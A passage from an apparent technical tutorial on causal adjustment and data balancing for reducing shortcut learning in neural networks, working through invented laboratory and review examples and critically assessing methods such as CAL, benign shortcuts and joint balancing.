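|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
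| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

Longer training almost eliminated the shortcut at correlations up to 0.95 and at 0.99, but reinforced it at a correlation of 1 (perfect confounding). Under perfect confounding, making the network about 400 times larger did not reduce the error, which went from 0.173 to 0.184.

Longer training does not always remove an imperfect shortcut, as Puli's two-layer network showed. The results probably differ because Puli's network could memorise a small, fixed set of exceptions, whereas Xu and colleagues appear to have generated new training batches throughout.

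Part of the data can also be perfectly confounded even when the overall correlation is well below 1. When Xu and colleagues tied appearance perfectly to four of the eight events and left it random for the others, the test error was 0.0488 on the first four and 0.0012 on the rest. An analyst should therefore check each class for examples that break the correlation.

With perfect confounding, which feature a model uses depends on which is easier to read. Xu and colleagues deliberately made the event harder to read than the appearance in their simulation. As they strengthened the event's signal in the video, the error at ρ = 1 fell from 0.263 to 0.003. The data still could not show which feature was the cause, but the model now happened to use the right one.

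Edits can supply the missing combinations. An analyst who knows that colour does not affect the sound can recolour a video to show the model an event with an appearance it never had in training. Xu and colleagues prove that, among models whose predictions don't change under such edits, the one with the lowest training loss is the causal predictor, even at ρ = 1. They acknowledge that this is close to true by definition, because forbidding any response to appearance leaves only the event and the scene to predict from. In the simulation, penalising changes in the prediction under these edits reduced the error from 0.183 to 0.001. On coloured digits with synthetic tones, the same penalty raised the share of correct tones from 16% to 93%.

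In a comparison with edits, IRM and similar methods received two environments with different pairings of events and appearances. They had errors of about 0.08, barely better than ERM. However, their errors were just as high on data like the training set, so they had failed to learn the task. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the environments could have identified the cause.

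Edits have to cover every shortcut that perfectly predicts the event. With three such shortcuts, the error was 0.16 without edits, 0.20 when the edits covered two of them, and 0.0001 when they covered all three. When each shortcut was only partly predictive, covering just one reduced the error from 0.004 to 0.0005.

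## Adjusting for the shortcut with the backdoor formula

An analyst who has recorded the shortcut S can use the backdoor formula to estimate how often the label Y would occur if someone set the causal feature C from outside. The formula averages over the values of S. Many debiasing papers cite it, but some of their methods compute a different quantity.

### The formula and an example

Suppose two laboratories each made and tested half of a set of molecules. Let S = 1 for laboratory A and 0 for laboratory B, C = 1 if a molecule has the functional group, and Y = 1 if the laboratory recorded it as mutagenic. Laboratory A mostly makes molecules with the group, and its assay is more likely to give a positive result for the same molecule. The graph has the arrows C → Y, S → C and S → Y, so S confounds the effect of C on Y. The numbers in this example are invented.

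| Laboratory | Functional group | Share of all molecules | Recorded as mutagenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 40% | 90% |
| A | no | 10% | 60% |
| B | yes | 10% | 50% |
| B | no | 40% | 20% |

Laboratory A made 80% of the molecules with the group, so the observed rate among them is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. It made 20% of the molecules without the group, so the observed rate among those is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28. The difference is 54 percentage points, but within each laboratory the group raises the rate by only 30.

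Now suppose a chemist decides at random which molecules get the group. This intervention deletes the arrow S → C. If Pₘ stands for probabilities after the deletion, the law of total probability gives

P(Y | do(C)) = Pₘ(Y | C) = Σₛ Pₘ(Y | C, s) Pₘ(s | C).

Observed data can replace both terms on the right. Each laboratory's assay works as before, so Pₘ(Y | C, s) = P(Y | C, s). With the arrow gone, C carries no information about the laboratory, and each laboratory still makes half the molecules, so Pₘ(s | C) = P(s). The result is the backdoor formula:

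P(Y | do(C)) = Σₛ P(Y | C, s) P(s).

In the example, the adjusted rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 with the group and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 without it. The difference is now 30 points, as it is within each laboratory. The observed rates average the same four numbers but weight them by P(s | C) instead of P(s). Reweighting the training examples can also produce the adjusted rates.

The formula holds under three conditions, where S may stand for several variables:

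- S blocks every backdoor path from C to Y.
- C does not affect S.
- Every value of S that occurs in the data occurs with every value of C. Statisticians call this condition positivity.

The backdoor formula changes nothing in the earlier molecule graph with an unrecorded family, S ← U → C → Y. In that graph P(Y | C, s) = P(Y | C), so the sum reduces to P(Y | C), and the formula cannot stop a model from relying on rings.

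The formula also does not suit anti-causal tasks, where Y causes C. In these tasks, C ← Y is itself a backdoor path, and no choice of S can block it. Changing C would not change Y, just as painting a shadow onto an X-ray would not make the patient ill.

An adjusted rate also depends on the assumed mix of values of S. If laboratory A made 90% of future molecules with the group and 90% of those without it, the correct rates would be 0.86 and 0.56.

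### Causal Attention Learning

Sui and colleagues used the backdoor formula to motivate Causal Attention Learning (CAL), a method for graph neural networks when nobody has recorded S. It tries to find the causal and shortcut parts of each molecule during training:

1. A graph neural network computes a vector for each atom.
2. Two small networks use these vectors to give each atom and each bond a score between 0 and 1. The scores form a soft mask. An atom with a score of 0.8 counts 80% towards the causal part and 20% towards the shortcut part.
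3. Each part passes through its own message-passing layer and readout, which produce a causal vector and a shortcut vector for the molecule.
4. Three classifiers use these vectors, each with its own loss.

The supervised loss trains a classifier to predict the label from the causal vector. The uniform loss trains another to give all classes equal probability when it receives the shortcut vector. For the intervention loss, the method adds each causal vector to the shortcut vector of a randomly chosen molecule in the same batch, and a third classifier has to predict the label of the molecule that supplied the causal vector. The total loss is

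L = L_supervised + λ₁ L_uniform + λ₂ L_intervention,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms. Once training is over, only the classifier that reads the causal vector makes predictions.

The uniform loss can work against its purpose by pushing the shortcut into the causal part. A shortcut predicts the label in the training data, so a classifier can use a shortcut vector that contains it to predict the label, and the loss penalises this. Moving the shortcut out of that vector lowers the loss. The network can also lower the loss by making the second classifier ignore its input, in which case the loss does nothing to separate the parts.

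Sui and colleagues argue that the causal part will not grow to include the whole graph, because it has more mutual information with the label than the full graph does. This cannot be literally true, since part of a graph cannot contain more information about the label than the whole. The part may still be easier for a network to learn from.

### Why random pairing is not adjustment

Suppose the masks work perfectly on 1,000 molecules from the two laboratories, so that the causal vector encodes only the functional group and the shortcut vector encodes only the laboratory. Of the 500 molecules with the group, 400 come from laboratory A, which recorded 360 of them as mutagenic. The other 100 come from laboratory B, which recorded 50 of them as mutagenic. Together, the laboratories recorded 410 of the 500, or 82%, as mutagenic.

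Random pairing attaches a shortcut vector from laboratory A to about 250 of these causal vectors and one from laboratory B to the rest. Each pair keeps the label of its causal vector. Since the pairing ignores the labels, about 205 molecules in each half are positive, again 82%. The classifier's best prediction is therefore 0.82 for either laboratory and, by the same reasoning, 0.28 for molecules without the group. The supervised loss leads to the same two numbers.

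The adjusted rate of 0.70 requires a causal vector paired with laboratory B to have a label drawn at laboratory B's rate of 50%. Random pairing instead keeps the vector's original label, which in most cases came from laboratory A, whose assay gives positive labels more often.

Random pairing forces the prediction to stay the same when the shortcut vector changes. Apart from numerical coincidences, this invariance gives the adjusted rates only if S has no effect on Y once C is known, or if C and S were independent to begin with. The first condition holds in the molecule graph with the unrecorded family, where the debiased graph also requires invariance. But the backdoor formula just returns P(Y | C) there, so it doesn't justify the method.

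### What the experiments found

Sui and colleagues tested CAL on 8,000 synthetic graphs. Each consists of a small shape (a house, cycle, grid or diamond) attached to a larger base, which is either a tree or a random graph. The task is to identify the shape. The bias, b, is the share of houses attached to a tree, and each of the other shapes is attached to a tree with probability 1 − b. Only the training data were biased. The table gives test accuracy in per cent without and with CAL for GCN, GAT and GIN, a network that sums the neighbours' vectors.

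| Network | Bias 0.1 | No bias (0.5) | Bias 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 84.94 → 89.38 | 90.94 → 95.12 | 86.00 → 93.31 |
| GIN | 87.50 → 93.19 | 96.74 → 96.94 | 89.62 → 95.25 |
| GAT | 84.62 → 92.44 | 92.69 → 96.66 | 87.62 → 92.56 |

GIN gives the clearest evidence that the method counteracts the shortcut, because it gained 5.6 points at a bias of 0.9 but only 0.2 without bias. GAT gained 4.9 points at a bias of 0.9 but also 4.0 without bias, so most of its gain is unrelated to the shortcut. The ordinary GCN's errors also fit this explanation, since it tended to mistake other shapes for a house when the graph contained a tree, and CAL reduced this tendency. However, the experiment cannot distinguish invariance from adjustment, because the shape defines the label in these data and the base has no effect on the label once the shape is known.

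The results on real data are much weaker. On six standard datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks, CAL raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.4 points, while the standard deviations over ten train-test splits ranged from 1.2 to 8.8 points. All 18 comparisons favoured CAL, but Sui and colleagues had searched over λ₁ and λ₂ and reported the best settings. They take the gains as evidence that distribution shifts are common in real datasets. But the training and test graphs came from the same datasets, so a shortcut that worked on the training graphs would usually work on the test graphs too.

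These results date from 2022. A follow-up, CAL+, stores past shortcut vectors to vary the pairings and encourages graphs of the same class to have similar causal vectors, according to *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024). In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs via Progressive Inference*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) report that their method beat the best of 11 earlier ones, including CAL, by 4.91% on average. Their method keeps the random pairing but removes the least causal-looking links over several rounds instead of separating the parts in one step. They also trained a network on the true causal subgraphs alone and found that the features it learned differed greatly from the "causal" features that existing methods extract.

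It is unclear how much the causal losses contribute. When Sui and colleagues paired each causal vector with the shortcut vector from its own graph, accuracy dropped sharply, though it stayed above an ordinary GCN's. But *Catch Causal Signals from Edges for Label Imbalance in Graph Classification* (2025) found that removing the uniform and intervention losses from CAL made little difference to accuracy when some classes were much more common than others.

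Gao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Causal Relationships Learning in Graph Neural Networks*, tested four other causal methods on synthetic graphs. Without a shortcut or added noise, ordinary training reached 48.3% accuracy and the four methods scored between 43.2% and 52.7%. When the graphs contained a shortcut, such methods helped but did not completely remove its influence.

### Unrecorded shortcuts, empty strata and mediators

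Most datasets contain no record of S. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (2023) notes that researchers working with graphs rarely know the complete set of confounders, and that even a complete set would have too many combinations of values to stratify. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) rejects the backdoor formula because the confounder it considers, a model's pretraining data, is often too large to access or stratify.

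Adjusting for an imperfect record of S can leave much of the bias. Suppose the analyst's record of the laboratory is wrong for a random 20% of molecules. Adjusting for this record gives rates of about 0.79 and 0.31, a difference of 48 points. The unadjusted difference was 54 points and the correct one is 30, so the adjustment removes only about a quarter of the bias. A mask or dictionary that a network has learned as a substitute for S could easily be less accurate than this record.

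*Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Zou, Jia and Bao, 2025) uses such a substitute in models that answer multiple-choice questions about film scenes. These models favour answers that share words with the question. The method encodes 1,000 correct answers from the training set and adds a weighted average of the encodings to the model's features. The weights depend on the question and the image, whereas the backdoor formula uses the fixed weights P(s). Weights that vary with the input are closer to P(s | C), which gives the unadjusted rates, so the method does not adjust for the confounder even if the answers represent it well.

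Their method did help on test questions chosen to exclude the shared words. The best model picked both the right answer and the right explanation for 18.4% of these questions, up from 15.7%, although its score on the original test questions fell from 53.3% to 52.2%. The answer dictionary alone raised the first figure only to 16.4%, and the rest of the gain came from combining it with a loss that used mismatched images.

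Even with a perfect record of S, some strata can be empty. If laboratory A had made only molecules with the group, the data could not provide an estimate of P(Y = 1 | C = 0, S = 1). This rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the adjusted rate for molecules without the group could be anything from 0.10 to 0.60. A neural network will still output a number for the missing combination, but that number depends on how the network extrapolates.

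Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, which used photographs of animals in different contexts. Some combinations, such as a fish in the sky, are almost impossible to photograph. They tested a method that divides the training images by context and looks for features that work in every division. Accuracy was fairly stable with two to four broad divisions but dropped sharply when each context had its own division.

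Merging contexts avoids empty strata but can cause a method to discard useful features. The birds photographed in the sky all had their wings spread, so a division that contained the sky also separated birds with spread wings from the rest. A method that discards whatever differs between divisions then discards the wings too, although they help to identify a bird. Wang and colleagues call the wings a mediator, a variable on the causal path from the image to the label.

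Adjusting for a mediator can erase a real effect. Suppose the functional group causes mutations only by producing a reactive compound M, so the graph is C → M → Y. Half the molecules have the group. The compound forms in 90% of these and in 10% of the others, and mutations follow in 80% of cases with the compound and 10% without it. The group then raises the mutation rate from 0.17 to 0.73. But with M in place of S in the backdoor formula, the estimated rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 with or without the group. Using M violates the condition that C must not affect the adjustment variable.

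Wang and colleagues' own method, CaaM, learns the divisions instead of using recorded contexts. One attention module is meant to extract causal features and a complementary one to extract context, and CaaM repeatedly uses the context to redivide the images. It reached 46.6% accuracy on the animal photographs, compared with 42.6% for an ordinary network and 41.5% for invariant risk minimisation with human-labelled contexts. CaaM penalises features whose relation to the label differs between divisions, so it too enforces invariance, although Wang and colleagues present it as backdoor adjustment.

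### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment can estimate an effect when the confounder is unrecorded, provided the analyst has recorded a suitable mediator. Let X be the cause, M the mediator and Z a hidden common cause of X and Y. Three conditions must hold:

- X affects Y only through M.
- No backdoor path from X to M is open.
- Conditioning on X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y.

The graph X → M → Y with X ← Z → Y satisfies them. The effect of X on M is unconfounded, so P(m | do(X)) = P(m | X). The only backdoor path from M to Y is M ← X ← Z → Y, which X blocks, so the backdoor formula gives the effect of M on Y by averaging over X. Combining the two steps gives

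P(Y | do(X)) = Σₘ P(m | X) Σₓ′ P(Y | m, x′) P(x′),

where x′ runs over all values of X, not just the one being set.

In an invented example, X is 1 half the time, and M is 1 in 90% of cases with X = 1 and 10% of cases with X = 0. With X = 1, Y occurs in 80% of cases if M = 1 and 60% if M = 0. With X = 0, the rates are 50% and 30%. The observed rate of Y is 78% with X = 1 and 32% with X = 0, a difference of 46 points. Averaging over X, Y would occur in 65% of cases if someone set M to 1 and in 45% if they set it to 0. The rate under do(X = 1) is 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 45% = 63%, and under do(X = 0) it is 47%, so the effect of X is 16 points.

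Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*, apply this idea to sentences such as "The wait time was endless", which express an opinion without emotional words. X is the prompt, M is the reasoning the model writes before answering, Y is its answer, and Z is bias from pretraining. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the same prompt 20 times to get different chains of reasoning.
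2. Group similar chains into clusters, typically eight. A cluster's share of the 20 chains serves as the estimate of P(m | do(X)).
3. Take the most central chain from each cluster and ask the model five times to improve it and answer again. The prompt includes training examples in which the model made similar mistakes. The share of each answer serves as the estimate of P(Y | do(m)).
4. Weight these shares by the size of the clusters and choose the answer with the highest total.

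On implicit opinions about restaurants, the method raised GPT-3.5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to 67.6, compared with 51.8 for voting, which takes the most common answer from several chains. For LLaMA-3, the scores were 71.6 and 67.8. LLaMA-3's score on all restaurant reviews, including those with explicit opinions, also fell less with the method when Ren and colleagues altered the reviews to mislead the model. It fell from 94.6 to 90.2 with the method and from 90.7 to 81.7 with voting.

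These gains are not good evidence for the causal explanation, because the front-door conditions are doubtful here. The model still has the prompt when it answers, so the prompt can affect the answer without going through the written reasoning. The model with the pretraining bias also writes the reasoning, so Z probably affects M as well.

Adjustment is also less necessary than it appears from the graph. Ren and colleagues choose the prompt themselves, which is already an intervention on X, so running the model repeatedly and counting its answers estimates P(Y | do(X)) directly, as the voting method does. The improvement more likely comes from the second round of reasoning and the examples of similar mistakes than from the adjustment. Step 3 also departs from the formula because it selects examples that resemble the current chain instead of averaging over prompts in proportion to P(x′). When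 Ren and colleagues replaced the similar examples with random ones, scores fell.

### Removing the shortcut at prediction time

We can also adjust when the model makes a prediction. A model trained on the original data, with each molecule's own laboratory and label, can learn all four rates in the table. Given a new molecule with the functional group, we can run the model once as if the molecule came from laboratory A and once as if from laboratory B, then average the results to get 0.70. This is real adjustment, unlike CAL's random pairing, because the model first learns how the label depends on both C and S. We do not need to know which laboratory the new molecule came from.

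*Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) applies this approach to images of skin lesions. The network combines an image's causal features with each entry in a learned dictionary of shortcut features and averages the predicted probabilities, giving every entry equal weight. This average matches the backdoor formula only if the entries represent the real shortcuts in their true proportions and the network has learned the correct probability for each combination.

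A designer who has recorded S during training can instead add an artificial shortcut and remove it later, as Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023) propose in *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing*. They trained networks to recognise attributes that correlated with gender, such as blond hair, in photographs of celebrities. During training, they attached a vector of zeros or ones to each image's features, depending on the person's gender. The network could then get its information about gender from this vector instead of the face. At test time, every image received the same vector of 0.5s.

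This raised accuracy for blond hair from 78.8% to 91.5% on a test set balanced by gender and hair colour. The difference between men and women in how often the network predicted "blond", averaged over the blond and non-blond groups, fell from 40.8 to 10.1 points. For attractiveness, the corresponding difference fell only from 26.2 to 24.1 points. Switching the planted vector from one gender to the other changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.26 for blond hair but only 0.01 for attractiveness. In the attractiveness task, the network had evidently kept inferring gender from the face, so removing the planted vector had little effect.

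Zhang and colleagues then made the planted vectors trainable and added a training step that increased the network's reliance on them. The difference fell to 5.2 points for attractiveness and 5.0 for blond hair. Averaging over the planted vectors approximates the backdoor adjustment if men and women are equally common and the network gets all its information about gender from the planted vector. If the network still gets some of that information from the face, averaging removes only part of the shortcut.

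The method is approximate because it averages the planted vectors and runs the network once, whereas the backdoor formula averages the network's probabilities. If the final classifier is linear before it converts scores to probabilities, averaging the inputs is equivalent to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which is called the normalised weighted geometric mean. For molecules with the functional group, the odds of a positive label are 9 to 1 at laboratory A and 1 to 1 at laboratory B. Their geometric mean is 3 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.75 instead of the backdoor formula's 0.70. Without the group, the approximation gives 0.38 instead of 0.40.

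Subtracting a counterfactual prediction is a different operation from backdoor adjustment. *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2020) uses it for models that describe how the objects in an image are related. Because annotators often choose vague relations such as "on", a model may say that a dog is "on" a surfboard when "standing on" would be more informative. Tang and colleagues run a trained model twice. The second time, they replace the visual features of the two objects with the average features from the training set but keep the object names and the surrounding image. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first leaves the contribution of what the dog and the surfboard look like.

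The metric is recall computed separately for each relation and then averaged, so that rare relations count as much as common ones. The table shows this average for one model, along with its recall on combinations of objects and a relation that never occurred in training. For both measures, the model could make 100 guesses per image.

| Method | Average over relations | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
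| Ordinary prediction | 15.8% | 14.5% |
| Reweighting rare relations | 21.9% | 0.9% |
| Resampling rare relations | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| Subtracting the counterfactual | 29.1% | 18.2% |

Overall recall fell, mostly because the method replaced common relations with more specific ones that the annotators had not used.

This subtraction outputs a difference in scores rather than a probability, and it does not average over S, so it is not backdoor adjustment. It cancels the influence of S exactly only if the model adds separate contributions from C and S. In the laboratory example, having the functional group multiplies the odds of a positive label by 6 at laboratory A and by 4 at laboratory B, so the difference in log-odds still depends on the laboratory.

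The model in the table adds its contributions, so the names and the surroundings cancel. This leaves the score from the objects' appearance minus the score from average features. The score from average features should be nearly the same for every image, yet without subtracting it, the appearance score reached only 17.6% on the average over relations. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from lowering the scores of relations that the model favours in every image, which corrects for their frequency more than for a shortcut in any particular image.

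## Balancing and reweighting the training data

Joint balancing changes the training data so that the shortcut S no longer predicts the label Y. Each example gets the weight

w(y, s) = P(Y = y) P(S = s) / P(Y = y, S = s).

The numerator is the share of examples that would have label y and shortcut value s if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually have both. Combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence therefore get weights above 1, and those that are more common get weights below 1. The weights preserve how often each label and each shortcut value occurs overall, and they don't change the mix of inputs within any combination.

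### An example with 1,000 images

An invented anti-causal task has 1,000 images, half with each label. The shortcut S agrees with the label in 90% of the images, and the causal feature C agrees in 75%. Among images with the same label, C and S are independent.

| S agrees with label | C agrees with label | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 675 | 0.56 | 375 |
| yes | no | 225 | 0.56 | 125 |
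| no | yes | 75 | 5 | 375 |
| no | no | 25 | 5 | 125 |

The two features point to different labels in the middle two rows. S is right in 225 of those 300 images, so the best predictor on the original data always follows S. It scores 90% in training but only 10% if the association reverses so that S agrees with the label 10% of the time. After weighting, the same two rows count as 500 images, and C is right in 375 of them. The best predictor then follows C and scores 75% both on the weighted data and after the reversal.

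Balancing makes the data less informative. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is 360, so the weighted images determine an average about as precisely as 360 equally weighted ones. Discarding images until all four combinations of label and shortcut value are equally common would instead leave 200, because the two rare combinations have 50 images each.

Balancing only the labels would change nothing here, because each label already makes up half the data. In other datasets, it can make the shortcut values less balanced. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the label Y is 1 for a quarter of the data. The shortcut S is 1 for all of that quarter and for a third of the rest, so it is 1 for half the data overall. Giving the two labels equal weight raises this share to two thirds.

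Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, distinguish three ways to balance classes, which can also balance combinations of label and shortcut. Subsetting discards examples from the larger groups, upsampling draws examples from the smaller groups more often, and upweighting multiplies their loss. Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average, but subsetting can behave differently. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that, in models with more parameters than they need to fit the data, subsetting the majority reduced errors on the minority but upweighting the minority did not. This is probably because such a model can memorise the rare examples, which brings their loss so close to zero that multiplying it makes little difference.

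### Four tasks, two successes at most

Schrouff and colleagues tested joint balancing on four tasks with different causal graphs. In each task, the network could detect S only through a feature of the input, such as a colour.

- Simple anti-causal: C ← Y ← U → S.
- Causal: C → Y ← U → S.
- Second shortcut: the simple anti-causal graph with another factor V, which hidden common causes link to Y and S.
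- Entangled: the simple anti-causal graph with an entangled part, Y → M ← S.

In the simple anti-causal task, a small convolutional network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Red or blue noise covered the top of each image. In the 30,000 original training images, 95% of the low digits had red noise, compared with 10% of the high digits. The second-shortcut task added a green cross at the top left or top right, and the cross's position also correlated with the label. In the entangled task, the noise was blue if the digit was high or S was 1, and red otherwise.

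The causal task was to predict from the text of an Amazon clothing review whether readers found it helpful. A hidden random variable influenced both the label and S, and S determined which meaningless suffix was added to some common words, as in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues. The language model BERT was fine-tuned on these reviews.

The table shows accuracy on data like the training set and on test data where the shortcut had no association with the label. Worst-group accuracy also refers to the second kind of data. (The paper's formula defines groups by shortcut value alone, but several of the reported figures are possible only if groups combine label and shortcut value.)

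| Task | Training data | Data like training | No association | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple anti-causal | original | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Simple anti-causal | jointly balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Causal | balanced by label only | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| Causal | jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |
| Second shortcut | jointly balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
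| Entangled | jointly balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

Balancing worked well in the simple anti-causal task. The network also stopped representing the colour. A classifier trained on the network's internal features identified the colour 99.6% of the time before balancing and 48.6% afterwards, which is about chance.

Part of the drop from 0.658 to 0.574 in the causal task comes from losing the shortcut's benefit on data where it works, although Schrouff and colleagues describe the drop as a serious drawback. Where the shortcut doesn't work, the balanced model was slightly more accurate and its worst-group accuracy was much higher. The comparison with penalised models below gives better evidence that balancing lost useful information.

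The second-shortcut result is hard to interpret. If balancing left the link between cross and label intact, a rule using only the cross would have been about 85% accurate on the balanced data. The network scored 77%, so it had not learned even this shortcut well. Its accuracy still fell by 12 points once the cross stopped predicting the label.

The zero in the entangled task follows from the design. In training, every high digit had blue noise, so red noise appeared only on low digits. In the test images, the colour depended on S alone, and the network evidently classified every high digit with red noise as low. This test was harsher than the others because it changed what determined the colour as well as how often S went with each label.

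### When balancing is enough

Consider all datasets that differ from the training data only in P(S | Y), the frequency of each shortcut value for each label. Schrouff and colleagues prove that the best model on balanced data has the same average loss on all of them if two independences hold in the original data:

1. C ⊥ S | Y.
2. (Y, C) ⊥ (trace of S, M) | S.

The first independence means that, for a given label, C has the same distribution whatever the shortcut value. The accuracy of a rule based on C therefore can't depend on how shortcut values are paired with labels. The second independence means that the rest of the input carries information about the label only through S. Balancing makes S uninformative about the label, so the rest of the input becomes uninformative too.

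They also call the resulting model optimal on every one of these datasets, which is too strong. In the example with 1,000 images, a model that follows S scores 90% on the original data, while one that follows C scores 75%. Their argument does show that no other model has a lower worst-case loss across these datasets.

The simple anti-causal graph satisfies both conditions. The causal graph violates the first, because Y is a collider between C and U. The second-shortcut and entangled graphs violate the second, because the cross and M carry information about the label even when S is known. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation is a warning and doesn't prove that balancing will fail.

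Balancing can fail even when the data satisfy both conditions, because a trained network may not be close to the best model. If its internal features mix C with the shortcut, the final layer may not be able to separate them, and balancing alone does not force the network to learn better features.

### Why balancing need not delete an arrow

In the simple anti-causal and entangled tasks, balanced data can be treated as if they came from the original graph without the arrow U → S. This works because Y and S act on the input in these tasks, and balancing makes Y and S independent without changing how they act on it. In a causal task, treating balanced data this way can be wrong.

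In an invented dataset of 1,200 book and clothing reviews, every book review is positive in tone and no clothing review is. Product type is U, tone is S and level of detail is C. Level of detail is unrelated to product type. Readers find all of the detailed book reviews helpful, half of the detailed clothing reviews and half of the brief book reviews helpful, and none of the brief clothing reviews helpful.

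| Detailed | Positive | Reviews | Helpful | Reviews after balancing | Helpful after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| yes | no | 300 | 150 | 400 | 300 |
| no | yes | 300 | 150 | 400 | 100 |
| no | no | 300 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

After balancing, half the positive reviews and half the others are helpful, as intended. But tone and detail, which were unrelated in the original data, are now related, since only a third of the positive reviews are detailed, compared with two thirds of the others. Tone also helps to predict the label even after balancing. Among detailed reviews, all the positive ones are helpful, compared with 75% of the others. If U had no arrow into S, tone would be unrelated to detail and would add nothing to the prediction.

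Write Q for probabilities in the balanced data. Schrouff and colleagues show that

Q(C | S) = Σᵧ P(C | S, y) P(y).

Y is a common effect of C and U, so P(C | S, y) generally varies with S, and the sum generally does too. In their simulation of a causal task, Y and S had no detectable association after balancing (p = 0.34), but C and S were clearly associated (p < 0.0001). Their proof also lists an anti-causal case as a counterexample. That case fails because its balanced data do fit the graph without the common cause, but the proof needs only one valid counterexample.

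This matters when a designer combines balancing with a training penalty on the association between the predictions Ŷ and the shortcut S. For causal tasks like this one, the theoretically recommended penalty makes Ŷ independent of S. If C is independent of S, the model can meet this requirement without discarding any of C. After balancing, C depends on S, so the same penalty pushes the model to discard part of C.

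Schrouff and colleagues found this pattern in the Amazon reviews. When they trained models on the original data, medium to strong penalties made accuracy nearly constant across test sets with different associations between label and shortcut, but with balanced training data, medium penalties made accuracy vary more. Training on balanced data also gave lower overall accuracy than training on the original data with a similar penalty, although balancing by subsetting leaves fewer reviews to learn from.

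For the anti-causal tasks, the researchers added a penalty on dependence between Ŷ and S among examples with the same label. The penalty made little difference in the simple task, which balancing had already solved. In the entangled task, a medium penalty brought accuracy without the association close to accuracy on the balanced data and greatly improved worst-group accuracy. With a second shortcut, the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance level. The researchers suspect that the network then relied entirely on the green cross, which the penalty did not cover.

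They therefore recommend a penalty for both tasks, without balancing in the causal task and with or without it in the entangled task. When there is a second shortcut, they recommend methods that handle several recorded factors together.

### Diagnosing a failure without the full graph

The same differences can help an analyst work out why balancing has failed. Schrouff and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the detection target and perceived gender as the shortcut. They trained the same image network in four ways and tested each version on balanced data. The gender gap is the difference between men and women in the network's average output, computed separately for blond and non-blond people and then averaged.

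| Training | Accuracy | Worst group | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.791 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 0.839 | 0.674 | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, pretrained network | 0.874 | 0.726 | 0.111 |
| Original data with penalty | 0.813 | 0.146 | 0.001 |

Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy but left it well below the average, so one of the conditions had probably failed. Assuming the task was anti-causal, the researchers considered three explanations:

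1. Poor internal features: pretraining on a large image collection should then help. It raised accuracy but did not clearly reduce the gender gap, so they looked elsewhere.
2. Entangled features: a penalty should then level off at a model that uses only C.
3. Another confounder: a penalty should then sharply reduce worst-group accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy fell to 0.146, so they concluded that another confounder was the likely cause. The evidence for this is thin, because none of the other 39 recorded attributes had a major correlation with hair colour in the balanced data. The confounder would have to be unrecorded or a combination of small effects. Judging by the figures, the penalised network also rarely predicted "blond" for anyone. That would produce a tiny gender gap, a very low score for blond people and, if most people in the test set were not blond, a fairly high average. A penalty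 that was too strong could have the same result.

### Deriving the weights from the graph

Causal bootstrapping, introduced by Little and Badawy (2019), resamples a dataset to imitate data from an experiment. Like an ordinary bootstrap, it draws examples with replacement, but it draws some more often than others, using weights derived from a causal graph.

The method targets P(X | do(Y)), the distribution of inputs we would see if someone set the label independently of everything that normally influences it. The intervention is on Y, not on C as in the previous section, so the method suits anti-causal tasks.

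In the simplest graph, a recorded factor S influences both the label and the input. To build the sample for label y, the method draws only from examples with that label, choosing example n with probability

1 / (N P(y | sₙ)),

where N is the number of examples in the whole dataset.

If the new dataset keeps the original label frequencies, the expected number of copies of each example is P(y) / P(y | sₙ), which is the joint balancing weight. In the example with 1,000 images, the expected number of copies is again 0.56 or 5.

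Other graphs give different weights. Suppose the confounder is unrecorded, but the disease Y affects the scan X only through a recorded biomarker B, which the confounder does not affect directly. This is the front-door setting, and the probability of drawing example n for label y becomes

P(bₙ | y) / (N P(bₙ | yₙ)).

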